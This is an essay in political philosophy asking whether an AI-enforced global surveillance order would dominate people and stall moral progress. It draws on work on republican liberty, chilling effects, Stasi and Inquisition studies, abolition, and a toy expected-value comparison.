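The best-known account of negative liberty is Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). The philosopher Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, summarises it as the idea that people are free as long as nobody prevents them from doing what they want, even if somebody could.

On this account, a minimal order might take little freedom from most people. A farmer who never wanted a plague weapon or a data centre could do nearly everything she did before, and a camera in her kitchen doesn't by itself stop her from doing anything. A total order would take much more freedom from her, because it would block things she wanted to do.

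Freedom also needs protection from violence, since a murderer interferes with his victim more completely than almost any law does. In his paper on surveillance, Bostrom counts an event as devastating civilisation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population. A 1% chance each year of an event that killed that many people would mean an average of 12 million deaths a year. Even someone who cared only about minimising interference could then reasonably accept a great deal of surveillance to prevent such an event.

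But this argument justifies only some of an imposed order's rules. Bostrom says it supports the ability to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of. That covers releasing a plague, but not campaigning against the ruler or founding a settlement he doesn't govern. So it could justify a minimal order's ban on weapons, but it gives much less support to the ban on competing powers and none to censorship. Within those limits, the argument doesn't require consent. Bostrom notes that, in theory, one dominant superpower could impose the safeguards on everyone else in a dire enough emergency.

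Someone who accepts the negative account can still worry about unchecked power, because it makes later interference more likely. If a restrained ruler blocks 1% of what people want to do, but there is a 20% chance that he or his successor turns harsh and blocks 60%, the expected share blocked is 12.8%. Nearly all of that comes from a change that may never happen. If the ruler could guarantee that neither he nor any successor would turn harsh, this reason for worry would disappear.

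### A master who never interferes

Republican philosophers would object even with that guarantee, because they hold that people are free only if nobody dominates them. ("Republican" here refers to an old tradition of thought about citizenship, not the American party.) Sparrow uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, in which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the interferer's decision and nothing forces him to respect the interests of the people affected, as they judge them.

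The two accounts disagree about ordinary laws as well as kind rulers. A tax interferes with people, but it needn't dominate them if they can challenge it and vote out the government that set it. A kind master dominates his slaves even if he lets them do whatever they like. Pettit compares such slaves to a bridled horse whose rider lets it choose the path.

Sparrow applies this to a superintelligent AI that is friendly to humanity. His starting point is a remark from 1970 by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets, and considers three ways in which a friendly AI might nevertheless leave people free:

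- **It interferes only when that is good for people.** A benevolent dictator is still a dictator. His power is compatible with freedom only if people can resist it when they disagree about what is good for them.
- **It asks people what they want and listens to the answer.** People also need some way to stop it if its reasons don't convince them. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but a superintelligence could defeat any such attempt.
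- **It will never want to harm anyone.** It could still do so if it wanted to, so people would remain subject to its will. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits.

He thinks people would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would create another danger, because its idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

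Under an AI-enforced order, the ruler dominates everyone else if the machines are loyal to him. If they aren't, the machines or whoever secretly controls them do. This is true even of a minimal order, because people can publish, trade and worship only as long as the ruler lets them. On this account, making the enforcers more loyal also makes his subjects less free, even if he adds no prohibitions, because soldiers who might refuse an unjust command are one of the few checks on him.

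In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that domination may sometimes be worth having. If Sparrow's argument works against a friendly AI, it also works against a perfectly good God, who could interfere whenever he chose and whom nobody could remove. Anyone who would like such a God to exist must reject one of the argument's premises. Luck suggests rejecting the idea that people should want as much freedom as possible.

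Luck supports this with a story about a decadent future humanity that decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. If humanity's AI can never act against human interests, people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. An AI that can overrule them stops the attack, which is the better outcome even though that AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have under a power that would overrule them only when that was right.

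This challenges the assumption that less freedom must be worse, not the claim that a friendly AI would make people less free. The challenge is fair if the alternative is a catastrophe. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but thinks they should regard that prospect as a threat.

The reply gives much less support to a human ruler. Luck's ideal dominator interferes only for the right reasons, and Luck isn't particularly confident that even a friendly AI would do that. A conqueror decides for himself which reasons are right. Luck also draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children because children would otherwise lose adequate care and intimacy. But parents' power ends when their children grow up, and a court can remove children from an abusive home. Gheaus's view that parents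 should choose the least dominating arrangement they can is more useful here. By that standard, a ruler who needed to search laboratories for pathogens would still have to accept some oversight of the searches.

People would be less dominated if they could contest the rules. According to Sparrow, Pettit requires that people be able to challenge the state's decisions in public, both for themselves and for the groups they belong to. Under a surveillance system, this might mean that anyone flagged could learn why and appeal to an independent judge. Voters could also repeal a ban that was no longer needed.

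All of this depends on whether the machines obey the judge or the ruler when the two disagree. If they obey the ruler, the hearing is only advisory. If they obey the judge, and would also carry out a vote to remove the ruler, people regain something close to the power to overthrow a government. A ruler who wanted to stop dominating people would therefore have to give up some of the control that makes his position secure.

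### What people stop reading

People may also restrict themselves before anyone interferes. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or action because they fear being watched or punished. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, that revealed how extensively the agency monitored the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, later used Wikipedia traffic to study how surveillance might affect people's access to information.

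Penney started with terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching articles on the English Wikipedia. People viewed them more than 81 million times from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19% after the disclosures in June 2013. Averages can mislead if traffic was already changing, so Penney also estimated the trend before the disclosures, the sudden change in June and the trend afterwards.

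| Articles | Immediate fall in monthly views | Trend after June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Almost 30% | No significant change |
| The same articles without the one on Hamas | Just under 20% | From rising to falling |
| The 31 that raters found most sensitive | More than 25% | From rising to falling |
| Comparison group of 25 on security agencies and similar subjects | Practically none | No significant change |

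The Hamas article received a huge number of views during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, which distorted the totals. Penney reported the results with and without that article. The immediate fall appears either way, but the evidence for a lasting decline depends on leaving the article out.

The comparison group makes it less likely that the fall came from Wikipedia losing readers overall, but it can't rule out every other cause. The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the disclosures, may have temporarily raised interest in terrorism, so some of the later fall could be that interest fading. The traffic data also count views rather than people, so they can't show who stopped reading or why. In a separate survey, 415 people rated how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. Their average rating was 2.62 on a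 scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint, which suggests some reluctance but not strong fear.

Other research is mixed. Penney describes Marthews and Tucker's study of Google searches, which also found a chilling effect after the disclosures. Sören Preibusch looked mainly at Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor, and found that changes in behaviour faded quickly. A 2013 experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform, although the volunteers may already have been unusually inclined to conform.

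Nobody blocked the Wikipedia articles, and Penney knew of no evidence that anyone had been punished for reading them. If readership fell because of surveillance, readers lost no freedom under a strict version of negative liberty, because they chose to stay away. Under a broader version, the fear that influenced their choice could count as a loss of freedom. On the republican account, such caution is to be expected from people who don't know how someone far more powerful will use information about them.

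An AI-enforced order could have a larger effect because people would know that machines read everything, and would hear about neighbours the system had wrongly flagged. A student might give up chemistry as a hobby after seeing an officer visit another hobbyist, even if the visit ended politely. People might also get used to the cameras, but after a generation it would be hard to tell whether they had regained their confidence or never had it. Penney's method needs data from before people knew about the surveillance, and no such data would exist for people born under the order.

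### What the Stasi did to trust

Evidence on longer-lasting effects comes from East Germany. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, asked whether people from areas with more Stasi informers were less trusting, less politically active and poorer after reunification in 1990. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

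Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. A simple comparison between areas could mislead, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers where people were already suspicious or rebellious. Each district's Stasi office ran its own surveillance, so the number of informers per person could change sharply at the border, while most other policy came from the central government and applied on both sides.

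They also predicted each county's density of informers from the average in the rest of its district, to remove the influence of purely local reasons for recruiting informers. Data on individuals came from a long-running household survey, and the researchers assigned people to the county where they lived in 1989, even if they moved later.

They expressed the results as the effect of raising informer density by one standard deviation, which is more than a third of the average density:

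- Trust in strangers fell by about 0.1 standard deviations.
- The share of people intending to vote fell by 4.5 percentage points.
- Monthly income fell by 84 euros on average, about as much as from 0.6 fewer years of schooling.
- The share of time people spent unemployed rose by 1.4 percentage points, and the probability of being self-employed fell by 1.6.

The effect on trust is small for any one person. If trust follows a bell curve, someone from the more heavily watched county has about a 53% chance of being less trusting than someone from the other county, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But the effect persisted after the Stasi was gone and applied to whole communities. Political interest and engagement were already lower just after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment did not become clear until the mid-1990s. This order fits the researchers' view that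 damaged trust and civic life later harmed the economy.

The main reason for doubt is that the estimated effect on trust depends on the method. Across all counties, people from places with more informers were slightly more trusting. The relationship became clearly negative only when Lichter and colleagues compared counties across borders and allowed for differences in population, industry and earlier unrest. They suggest that the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that began with more trust and better economic prospects, which would hide the harm in a simple comparison. They also found that industrial output and employment didn't change sharply at the borders. These figures come from their working paper, but their main finding in the 2021 journal version is also persistently lower trust.

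### Could cameras make people more trusting?

Bostrom suggests that the Panopticon might have the opposite effect. If it nearly eliminated many forms of crime, people could take up beneficial practices that a lack of trust now prevents, such as letting strangers stay in their homes or leaving children to play unsupervised.

The East German evidence doesn't directly test this idea, because the Stasi relied on informers. Any friend might be one, so people had reason to be wary of one another. A camera that everyone knows about gives them less reason to suspect their friends. The Stasi also worked in secret and concentrated on political opposition, whereas Bostrom's system is meant to stop violence that almost everyone condemns. Someone who doesn't fear the police but is very afraid of burglars might feel safer with the cameras.

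In one respect, though, the Panopticon would go further than the Stasi. Only a small minority of East Germans were informers, but under the Panopticon everyone who visited a friend would bring a device that recorded evidence for the authorities. This would be less of a betrayal than informing, because visitors would do it openly and involuntarily, but the friend still couldn't speak in confidence.

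Cameras might also increase cooperation without increasing trust. Suppose people will lend a bicycle to a stranger only if they have at least a 95% chance of getting it back. Without cameras, 90% of strangers would return it, so nobody lends. With cameras, 99% return it and lending becomes common. The lenders have learned that the police are effective, but nothing new about whether strangers are honest. If the cameras failed, or people came to fear the officers who watched the recordings, lending could stop again.

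Bostrom's suggestion is plausible for a system that punishes only violence and theft and whose officials people can hold to account. It is much less plausible under a ruler who also uses the recordings to find his critics. His subjects might be willing to lend a stranger a bicycle but still be afraid to criticize the ruler to her.

### When enforcement gets cheaper

Better detection could make punishment less severe. Suppose deterring someone takes an expected punishment of 8, as it did in the earlier example of a person who felt no duty to obey. A ruler who catches 10% of offenders then needs a penalty of 80, but one who catches 80% needs a penalty of only 10. Bostrom also notes that more effective social control could reduce the need for harsh sentences.

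But the ruler may use the savings to watch more people. A surveillance budget of $1.4 billion a year would cover about 16,000 people at $87,600 each, the 2022 price for the human-level AI watchers described earlier. At Bostrom's hypothetical $140, it would cover 10 million, so about 600 times as many people would lose their privacy for the same spending. When surveillance was expensive, a police chief had to choose whose life to record, and most people escaped because watching them wasn't worth the money.

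A restriction can also come to affect more people because the forbidden activity becomes cheaper, as with the ban on powerful computers. If the number of owners it covers rises a thousandfold and the cost of inspecting each one falls to a ten-thousandth, the ruler interferes with a thousand times as many people while spending a tenth as much.

Bostrom thinks that at $140 a person the Panopticon would plausibly save money overall, because societies would need to spend less on police, courts and prisons. It would then appear in public accounts as a saving, even though everyone on Earth would have to wear a camera.

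## What enforcement does to culture and moral progress

The accounts of an AI-enforced order would show savings on police and prisons but not the reforms that surveillance had prevented. Moral progress means lasting improvement in a society's moral beliefs, institutions or conduct. Much of it began with people who did or said things that most of their neighbours condemned. An order that could find such people early might stop a change before the public heard of it.

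### From breaking a norm to changing the law

Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney give two recent examples of moral change in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026). The public once disapproved of same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, and the law banned both. Opinion softened over several decades while the bans were still in force, and the law changed last. Schneier and Penney argue that this required a counterculture that could experiment and eventually show everyone else that morality can change. They draw on Penney's new book, *Chilling Effects*, in which he argues that surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority make people conform, and that combining them strengthens the effect.

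Weak enforcement allows many people to accept something while the law still forbids it. Two men could live together for twenty years under a ban on homosexuality because the police rarely looked, and their neighbours could discover that they were ordinary people. Schneier and Penney expect AI systems to detect almost any offence and fine the offender on the spot. Few couples would take the risk under such a system, and their neighbours would have little besides their existing beliefs by which to judge them.

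Other people then have to hear about the new way of living, some of them have to organise, and lawmakers have to respond. An order could interfere at each of these steps without banning all criticism. It could, as China does, keep news from people who aren't looking for it and remove posts that might bring supporters together. If a movement still forms, a ruler who holds no elections can ignore it.

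Modest interference at every step has a large combined effect. Suppose that in a free society a new moral idea has a 60% chance of getting through each of the four steps, and so a 13% chance of getting through all four. If enforcement lowers each chance by a third, to 40%, the overall chance falls to 2.6%, a reduction of four-fifths.

Social progress is still possible when this kind of experimentation is chilled, although Schneier and Penney conclude otherwise. Gay people formed relationships and organisations even while police enforced laws against homosexuality, sometimes brutally. Cameras can also help reformers. During the American civil rights movement, television showed northerners how violently southern authorities treated protesters, and embarrassed northern businesses pressed their southern branches to desegregate. But the public saw those pictures because broadcasters could show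 them. In an AI-enforced order, the ruler would own most of the footage and could withhold it.

### How Britain turned against slavery

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", once captained a slave ship. He raped, tortured and killed captives on his voyages and, though deeply religious, felt no scruples about it. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade. The example comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who uses abolition to study how societies change their minds about right and wrong.

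British abolitionists formed a committee in 1787, according to the Sentience Institute's chronology. Within a few years, as HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes, Britain was full of antislavery pamphlets, poems and sermons. Local groups petitioned Parliament, and people of different classes and churches boycotted sugar grown by enslaved people. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time, but activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people across the Atlantic revived it. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

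Anderson thinks argument alone could not have done this. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes how the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet accepted that slavery violated people's rights, but worried that emancipation would cause economic collapse and ruin slaveholders. He therefore proposed a gradual process that would have kept many people enslaved for decades, yet he wanted equality for women at once. Anderson attributes the difference to bias, which affected Condorcet even though he was intelligent and on the right side of the question, because he didn't have to live with the delay.

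Anderson thinks powerful people tend to mistake rules that suit them for rules that everyone can accept. To correct the mistake, the people at the bottom have to use what she calls contention, which means complaining, making demands and disrupting ordinary life until others can't ignore them. Enslaved people, for example, ran away, left plantations without a pass, broke tools, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that enslaved people were happier than poor workers in the North, but Anderson points out that enslaved people kept escaping north while no free workers travelled south asking to be enslaved.

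Escapes were evidence that enslaved people were not content. If machine surveillance had stopped every escape before it began, it would also have suppressed this evidence, and slaveholders could have pointed to quiet plantations as proof that people were content. Enforcement can therefore make an unjust rule look more acceptable than it is, even to an official who wants to know the truth.

The moral argument also continued after slavery was abolished. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes how Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and other societies tried different systems of free labour. Freed people contested the terms, and this was critical in shaping what others understood freedom to mean. An order that abolished slavery by decree and then banned strikes would have stopped that argument before it was finished.

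Abolition is only one case, and Anderson's reading of it is open to challenge. Economic change and international politics may have mattered as much as moral contention. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his history of British abolitionism, Brown traces the campaign's timing to conditions that the American Revolution and its aftermath created. Some victims, such as pigs, also can't contend for themselves, so any progress in how people treat them depends on others speaking for them. And movements can be reactionary, so an order that suppressed them all would prevent some disasters too.

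Historians also disagree about whether the end of slavery was inevitable, a question 80,000 Hours asked Brown about in another interview. If industrial societies would eventually have abandoned slavery anyway, suppressing the abolitionists would only have delayed its end, though that would still have been terrible for the people who lived and died enslaved in the meantime. If abolition depended on a small group meeting at the right moment, suppressing that group might have prevented it altogether.

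### Rulers who are sure they are right

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives reasons not to trust a ruler to suppress only harmful movements. Anyone who silences an opinion because he thinks it is false assumes that he can't be mistaken. The opinion may be true, or contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to defend the truth forget the reasons for it and hold it as a prejudice. Mill extended the argument from opinions to conduct, and wanted people to try different "experiments of living" so that others could see how they turned out.

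Good intentions don't remove the danger. Mill's example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered one of the best and most enlightened rulers in history. Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would tear society apart.

A ruler could object that every government acts on beliefs that might be wrong. Nobody would let a laboratory release a plague just because the ban on plagues could be a mistake. Mill replied that people may act on a belief as long as others remain free to contest it. By this reasoning, a ruler may ban plague weapons, but may not ban people from arguing that the rule is too broad or that the inspectors abuse it. The ruler has a much better reason for censorship when an argument itself contains instructions for the weapon.

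Mill thought persecution could suppress the truth. He noted that the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Martin Luther, and that the authorities had put it down each time. He thought truth's real advantage was that people would keep rediscovering it until it appeared at a time when it could survive. Suppose an idea reappears twenty times, with a 10% chance of surviving each time. Its chance of surviving at least once is 88%. If permanent surveillance cuts each chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 2%. Persecutors used to die, lose interest or run out of money, but AI enforcement might continue without any of these interruptions.

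How much a permanent order would lose depends on how much its founders got wrong. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that even modern liberal societies are probably committing some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. One of his reasons is that nearly every earlier society sanctioned slavery, conquest, torture or something similar, and many of the people responsible thought they were behaving well. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves.

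His other reason is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It may be mistaken about whose interests count, what harms them, how severely to punish, or how much it owes to foreigners and future generations. Suppose people are 95% confident that they are right on each of 15 independent questions. Their confidence that they are right on all of them should be

0.95^15 ≈ 46%

so they should think it more likely than not that at least one answer is badly wrong. The result depends on how the errors are related. If at most one of the 15 mistakes could be real, the chance of having made one rises to 75%. If a single flaw in people's thinking would produce all 15 at once, the chance could be as low as 5%. Williams thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would be longer than 15 and many of the possible errors exclude each other.

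He concludes that societies should work urgently on finding their mistakes and stay flexible enough to correct them. Finding them takes progress in science as well as ethics, and the discoveries have to reach decision-makers. Correcting them takes spare wealth and laws that can change. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to prevent the southern states from seceding. If enough states had ratified it, the US government could never have abolished slavery. An AI-enforced constitution could entrench such a mistake more reliably, since no civil war would overturn it.

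Williams would consider giving up some privacy to surveillance if the resulting social and psychological data helped people discover moral mistakes faster. His whole argument assumes that there are moral facts to be mistaken about. Someone who thinks morality is whatever a society believes has no reason to call a society wrong because its moral beliefs are frozen, though its members may still suffer under rules they would have changed.

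### Security and fear

Censorship is only one influence on a society's morals, and an order that kept people safe might improve them in other ways. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell examine why people sometimes extend moral concern beyond their own group, and compare hostility to outsiders with the armour of the water flea. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour uses energy and slows them down. Buchanan and Powell suggest that people likewise develop a narrow, tribal morality when they detect signs of attack, disease or competition from other groups. In safer conditions, openness is more useful because it lets people gain from trade and alliances. They compare this response to a dial rather than a switch, since a society can be generous in some respects and tribal in others.

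From this they derive three hypotheses. Inclusive morality will be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. It can erode if harsh conditions return, or if many people believe they have. People may believe this wrongly, especially when somebody powerful benefits from spreading the belief.

The first hypothesis supports the case for a benevolent order. If such an order ended war, epidemics and poverty everywhere, it might create better conditions for moral concern than any society has had. But Buchanan and Powell claim only that favourable conditions are necessary. People tend to favour their own group even when they feel no hostility towards others. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in a review of the book, describe tribal dispositions as dormant in secure times, which implies that a new threat could wake them.

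The third hypothesis is bad news for an order that people tolerate because it protects them from catastrophe. The ruler of such an order gains from keeping people frightened, even after the danger has shrunk, and mass screening would produce many false alarms that he could use to do so. He might make people safer than ever while convincing them that enemies are everywhere, which would have the same moral effects as real danger.

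All of this rests on an evolutionary hypothesis about early humans, and Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that it is notoriously difficult to infer reliably how they lived. They say their case against pessimism needs only the weaker claim that human moral responses are flexible. Sauer (2019) objects that they have conceded too much to the pessimists, because if concern for outsiders collapses in harsh conditions, it fails where it matters most. A supporter of the order could use this objection to argue that an open world prone to disasters would keep losing the moral progress it made.

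### What earlier censors left behind

Economists have measured the effects of three long campaigns against forbidden ideas. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) studies members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750. When the Church began banning books, the authors it censored were better scholars than those it didn't. The gap narrowed over time, which is consistent with talented people moving into safer subjects.

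The researchers used this pattern to estimate a model in which scholars choose between ideas the Church accepts and ideas it doesn't. They concluded that censorship reduced average log publications per scholar by 30%. (Taking logarithms reduces the influence of a few very productive authors, so this doesn't mean that total publications fell by 30%.) About half of the reduction came from banned books becoming harder to get, and the other half from scholars choosing compliant work. A list of banned books would therefore miss much of the damage, because it couldn't include books that scholars were afraid to write. The estimate depends on the model because there is no uncensored Italy to compare with.

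*The Long-Run Effects of Religious Persecution* (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021) uses records of more than 67,000 trials held by the Spanish Inquisition between 1480 and 1820 to compare towns by how intensely the Inquisition persecuted people there. Towns with more persecution are poorer, less educated and less trusting today, even after allowing for earlier wealth and religiosity. The paper estimates local incomes partly from how brightly places are lit at night. It also estimates that Spain would now produce about 4% more if the Inquisition had never operated.

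This is a striking claim about an institution that ended two centuries ago, and unknown differences between towns could explain part of it. But inquisitors lived partly on fines and confiscated property, so they had a motive to visit rich towns. That would make persecution look less harmful than it was.

The third case is China under the Qing dynasty, which punished people for writings it considered subversive. *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, by the economic historian Melanie Meng Xue, compares changes in places where the authorities persecuted someone between 1660 and 1788 with changes elsewhere over the same period. In places with a persecution, the number of local charitable organisations fell by an average of 38% in each subsequent decade. People in these areas are also less trusting and less politically engaged in the long run, and the areas have provided fewer public goods such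 as basic schooling. Charities have little to do with sedition, so people seem to have withdrawn from public life in general.

None of these studies measures moral progress. They measure publications, incomes and charities, and someone could write fewer books while becoming kinder. The people studied also lived in a world with other countries. Galileo, confined to his house by the Inquisition, published his last major book in the Dutch city of Leiden in 1638. A world order would leave no foreign city to publish in, so the damage to ideas could be greater than it was in Italy. The comparisons between towns would also miss any harm that affected every town equally.

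Other differences mean that the historical figures overstate the harm. The Inquisition used torture and execution, and it policed belief for its own sake, whereas a minimal order might punish nobody for an opinion. AI might also keep science and the economy growing even while human scholars stayed silent. That would spare people the poverty that followed persecution in Spain, but the ruler would lose a warning that something was wrong.

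### Moral gains imposed by force

Powerful states have sometimes imposed moral reforms on people who didn't want them. After 1807, the British navy spent decades suppressing the slave trade, and the other European empires gave it up only after being "cajoled or coerced", in the words of the Acton Institute. If Britain had waited for every slave-trading society to give up the trade willingly, many more people would have been enslaved. If an AI-enforced order abolished forced labour everywhere, the people it freed would have good reason to be glad, even if nobody had voted for it.

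The navy was enforcing a conclusion that Britons had reached through twenty years of open argument, in which the slave traders had fought back and lost. It stopped ships but didn't censor pamphlets, so people could go on arguing about slavery, empire and Britain's motives. A ruler who had suppressed such arguments in 1780 would have used his navy to protect the slave trade. The example therefore supports using force to protect people from a known wrong, but not to suppress the arguments through which they might discover others.

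### Time to think

Another argument for the order is that moral progress needs time, and extinction would end it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, having made itself safe from extinction, works out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Someone would have to maintain that safety, and an AI-enforced order could stop wars, plagues and a rush to claim the galaxy while people studied ethics for centuries.

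An AI-enforced order might also need to stop people from making their own beliefs impossible to change. MacAskill predicts in a Forethought essay that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion, and communities might press their members to do the same with whatever views were respectable at the time. A rule against such irreversible changes would restrict people's freedom, but it could leave a society more able to learn.

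But security leads to reflection only if the ruler also allows arguments against himself, lets people live by different rules to see how they fare, and eventually acts on the result. MacAskill notes that moral progress often depends on having to justify oneself to opponents, whom a dictator never has to meet.

Long lives could slow moral change as well. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones take their place. If moral progress works in the same way, moral views might change very little, even after long reflection, in a society whose members live for thousands of years and design their successors to agree with them.

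These objections apply to a long reflection under a ruler who controls the discussion, but much less to an order that bans only weapons of mass destruction and irreversible steps, protects dissenting communities, and gives up power once people decide what to do. The difficulty is getting a conqueror to build such an order and keep his promise to give up power.

### Leaving ethics to AI

The ruler could also have AI systems do the moral thinking. Millions of copies could examine every ethical theory, study the results of past reforms, and look for victims everyone had overlooked. They might notice a mistake centuries before people would. They wouldn't share a slave owner's financial interest in the answer, and they could interview billions of people, whereas Condorcet relied mainly on his own reasoning.

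Anderson's account of moral inquiry suggests limits to what AI could learn by simulating new ways of living. She distrusts simulated deliberation, in which a philosopher imagines a situation and consults his reaction to it, because even people who think very carefully about a real decision are often surprised by the consequences. AI might simulate a new way of living much more accurately than a philosopher can, but people may not know what they can accept until they have tried it. Interviews are also unreliable, because people who fear the ruler will tell his machines what he wants to hear.

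The ruler also trains the AI systems that advise on moral questions. If slaveholders in 1780 had trained an AI moral adviser on their own books, its training data would have included many arguments that slavery was kind. Independent developers could train advisers on different sources and let them criticise one another, but this requires the ruler to tolerate AI systems he doesn't control. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, the order could also harm the advisers, which the ruler would have trained not to complain.

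If AI advisers tell a ruler that his order is unjust, he can act on the advice, or he can treat it as a sign of value drift and reset them. An institution that had shut down moral inquiry to prevent drift would never receive the advice. AI could therefore do a great deal for moral progress, but only if the ruler had bound himself to listen.

### Comparing a frozen order with an open world

An invented example shows how one might weigh survival against moral progress. Score the best future at 1 and extinction at 0. Suppose a frozen order, which never improves morally, is worth 0.1 and has a 95% chance of surviving. Its expected score is

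0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095

Now suppose that an open world, if it survives, has a 20% chance of reaching 1 and otherwise stays at 0.1. Its expected score given survival is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

The open world does better when its chance of surviving, s, is above about 34%, since 0.28s then exceeds 0.095. On these numbers, it can be the better choice even if it is more likely than not to destroy itself.

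Other assumptions give very different answers. Each row of the table changes one thing and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | Frozen order's expected score | Open world's score if it survives | Chance of survival the open world needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 0.28 | 34% |
| The open world has only a 5% chance of reaching 1 | 0.095 | 0.145 | 66% |
| A world without moral progress is worth 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.6 | 79% |
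| The open world also has a 20% chance of ending at −0.5 | 0.095 | 0.16 | 59% |
| The open world also has a 20% chance of ending at −1 | 0.095 | 0.06 | It loses even if survival is certain |
| The order has a 5% chance of reaching 1 | 0.138 | 0.28 | 49% |
| The order has a 20% chance of reaching 1 | 0.266 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Extinction scores 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.28 | 21% |
| Extinction scores −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 50% |

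An open world can become much worse as well as much better. People might use their freedom to create and torture vast numbers of beings, and if such outcomes are bad and likely enough, the frozen order is the better choice even though it never improves. But the frozen order could be terrible too, and if its value is negative, its high chance of survival counts against it.

Human extinction is hard to score. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. Failing that, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle this part of the universe. A score above 0 reflects these possible successors, while a negative score reflects the deaths of everyone alive. The higher the score, the less important it is for humanity to survive.

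The argument for openness is much stronger if people can soon find defences against the worst weapons, because the open world's chance of surviving falls the longer the danger lasts. If it runs a 1% risk of extinction each year for a century, it has a 37% chance of surviving, just above the 34% it needs. If the danger lasts two centuries, that chance is 13% and the open world's expected score drops to about 0.04. The order's expected score is still about 0.09, assuming it faces the same 5% risk in its second century as in its first.

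The comparison also leaves out anything in between. Suppose an order enforces only a few bans, allows argument and experiment, and lets people change the rules. If it has a 90% chance of surviving and a 15% chance of reaching 1, its expected score is 0.21. The open world would need a 76% chance of survival to beat that.

The comparison so far assumes that whoever makes it knows how good the frozen order is. A ruler who has silenced his critics will probably rate it much higher than 0.1, and nobody will be free to dispute his rating. If he thinks a world without further moral progress is worth 0.9, he would keep his order frozen unless the open world had a 93% chance of survival.
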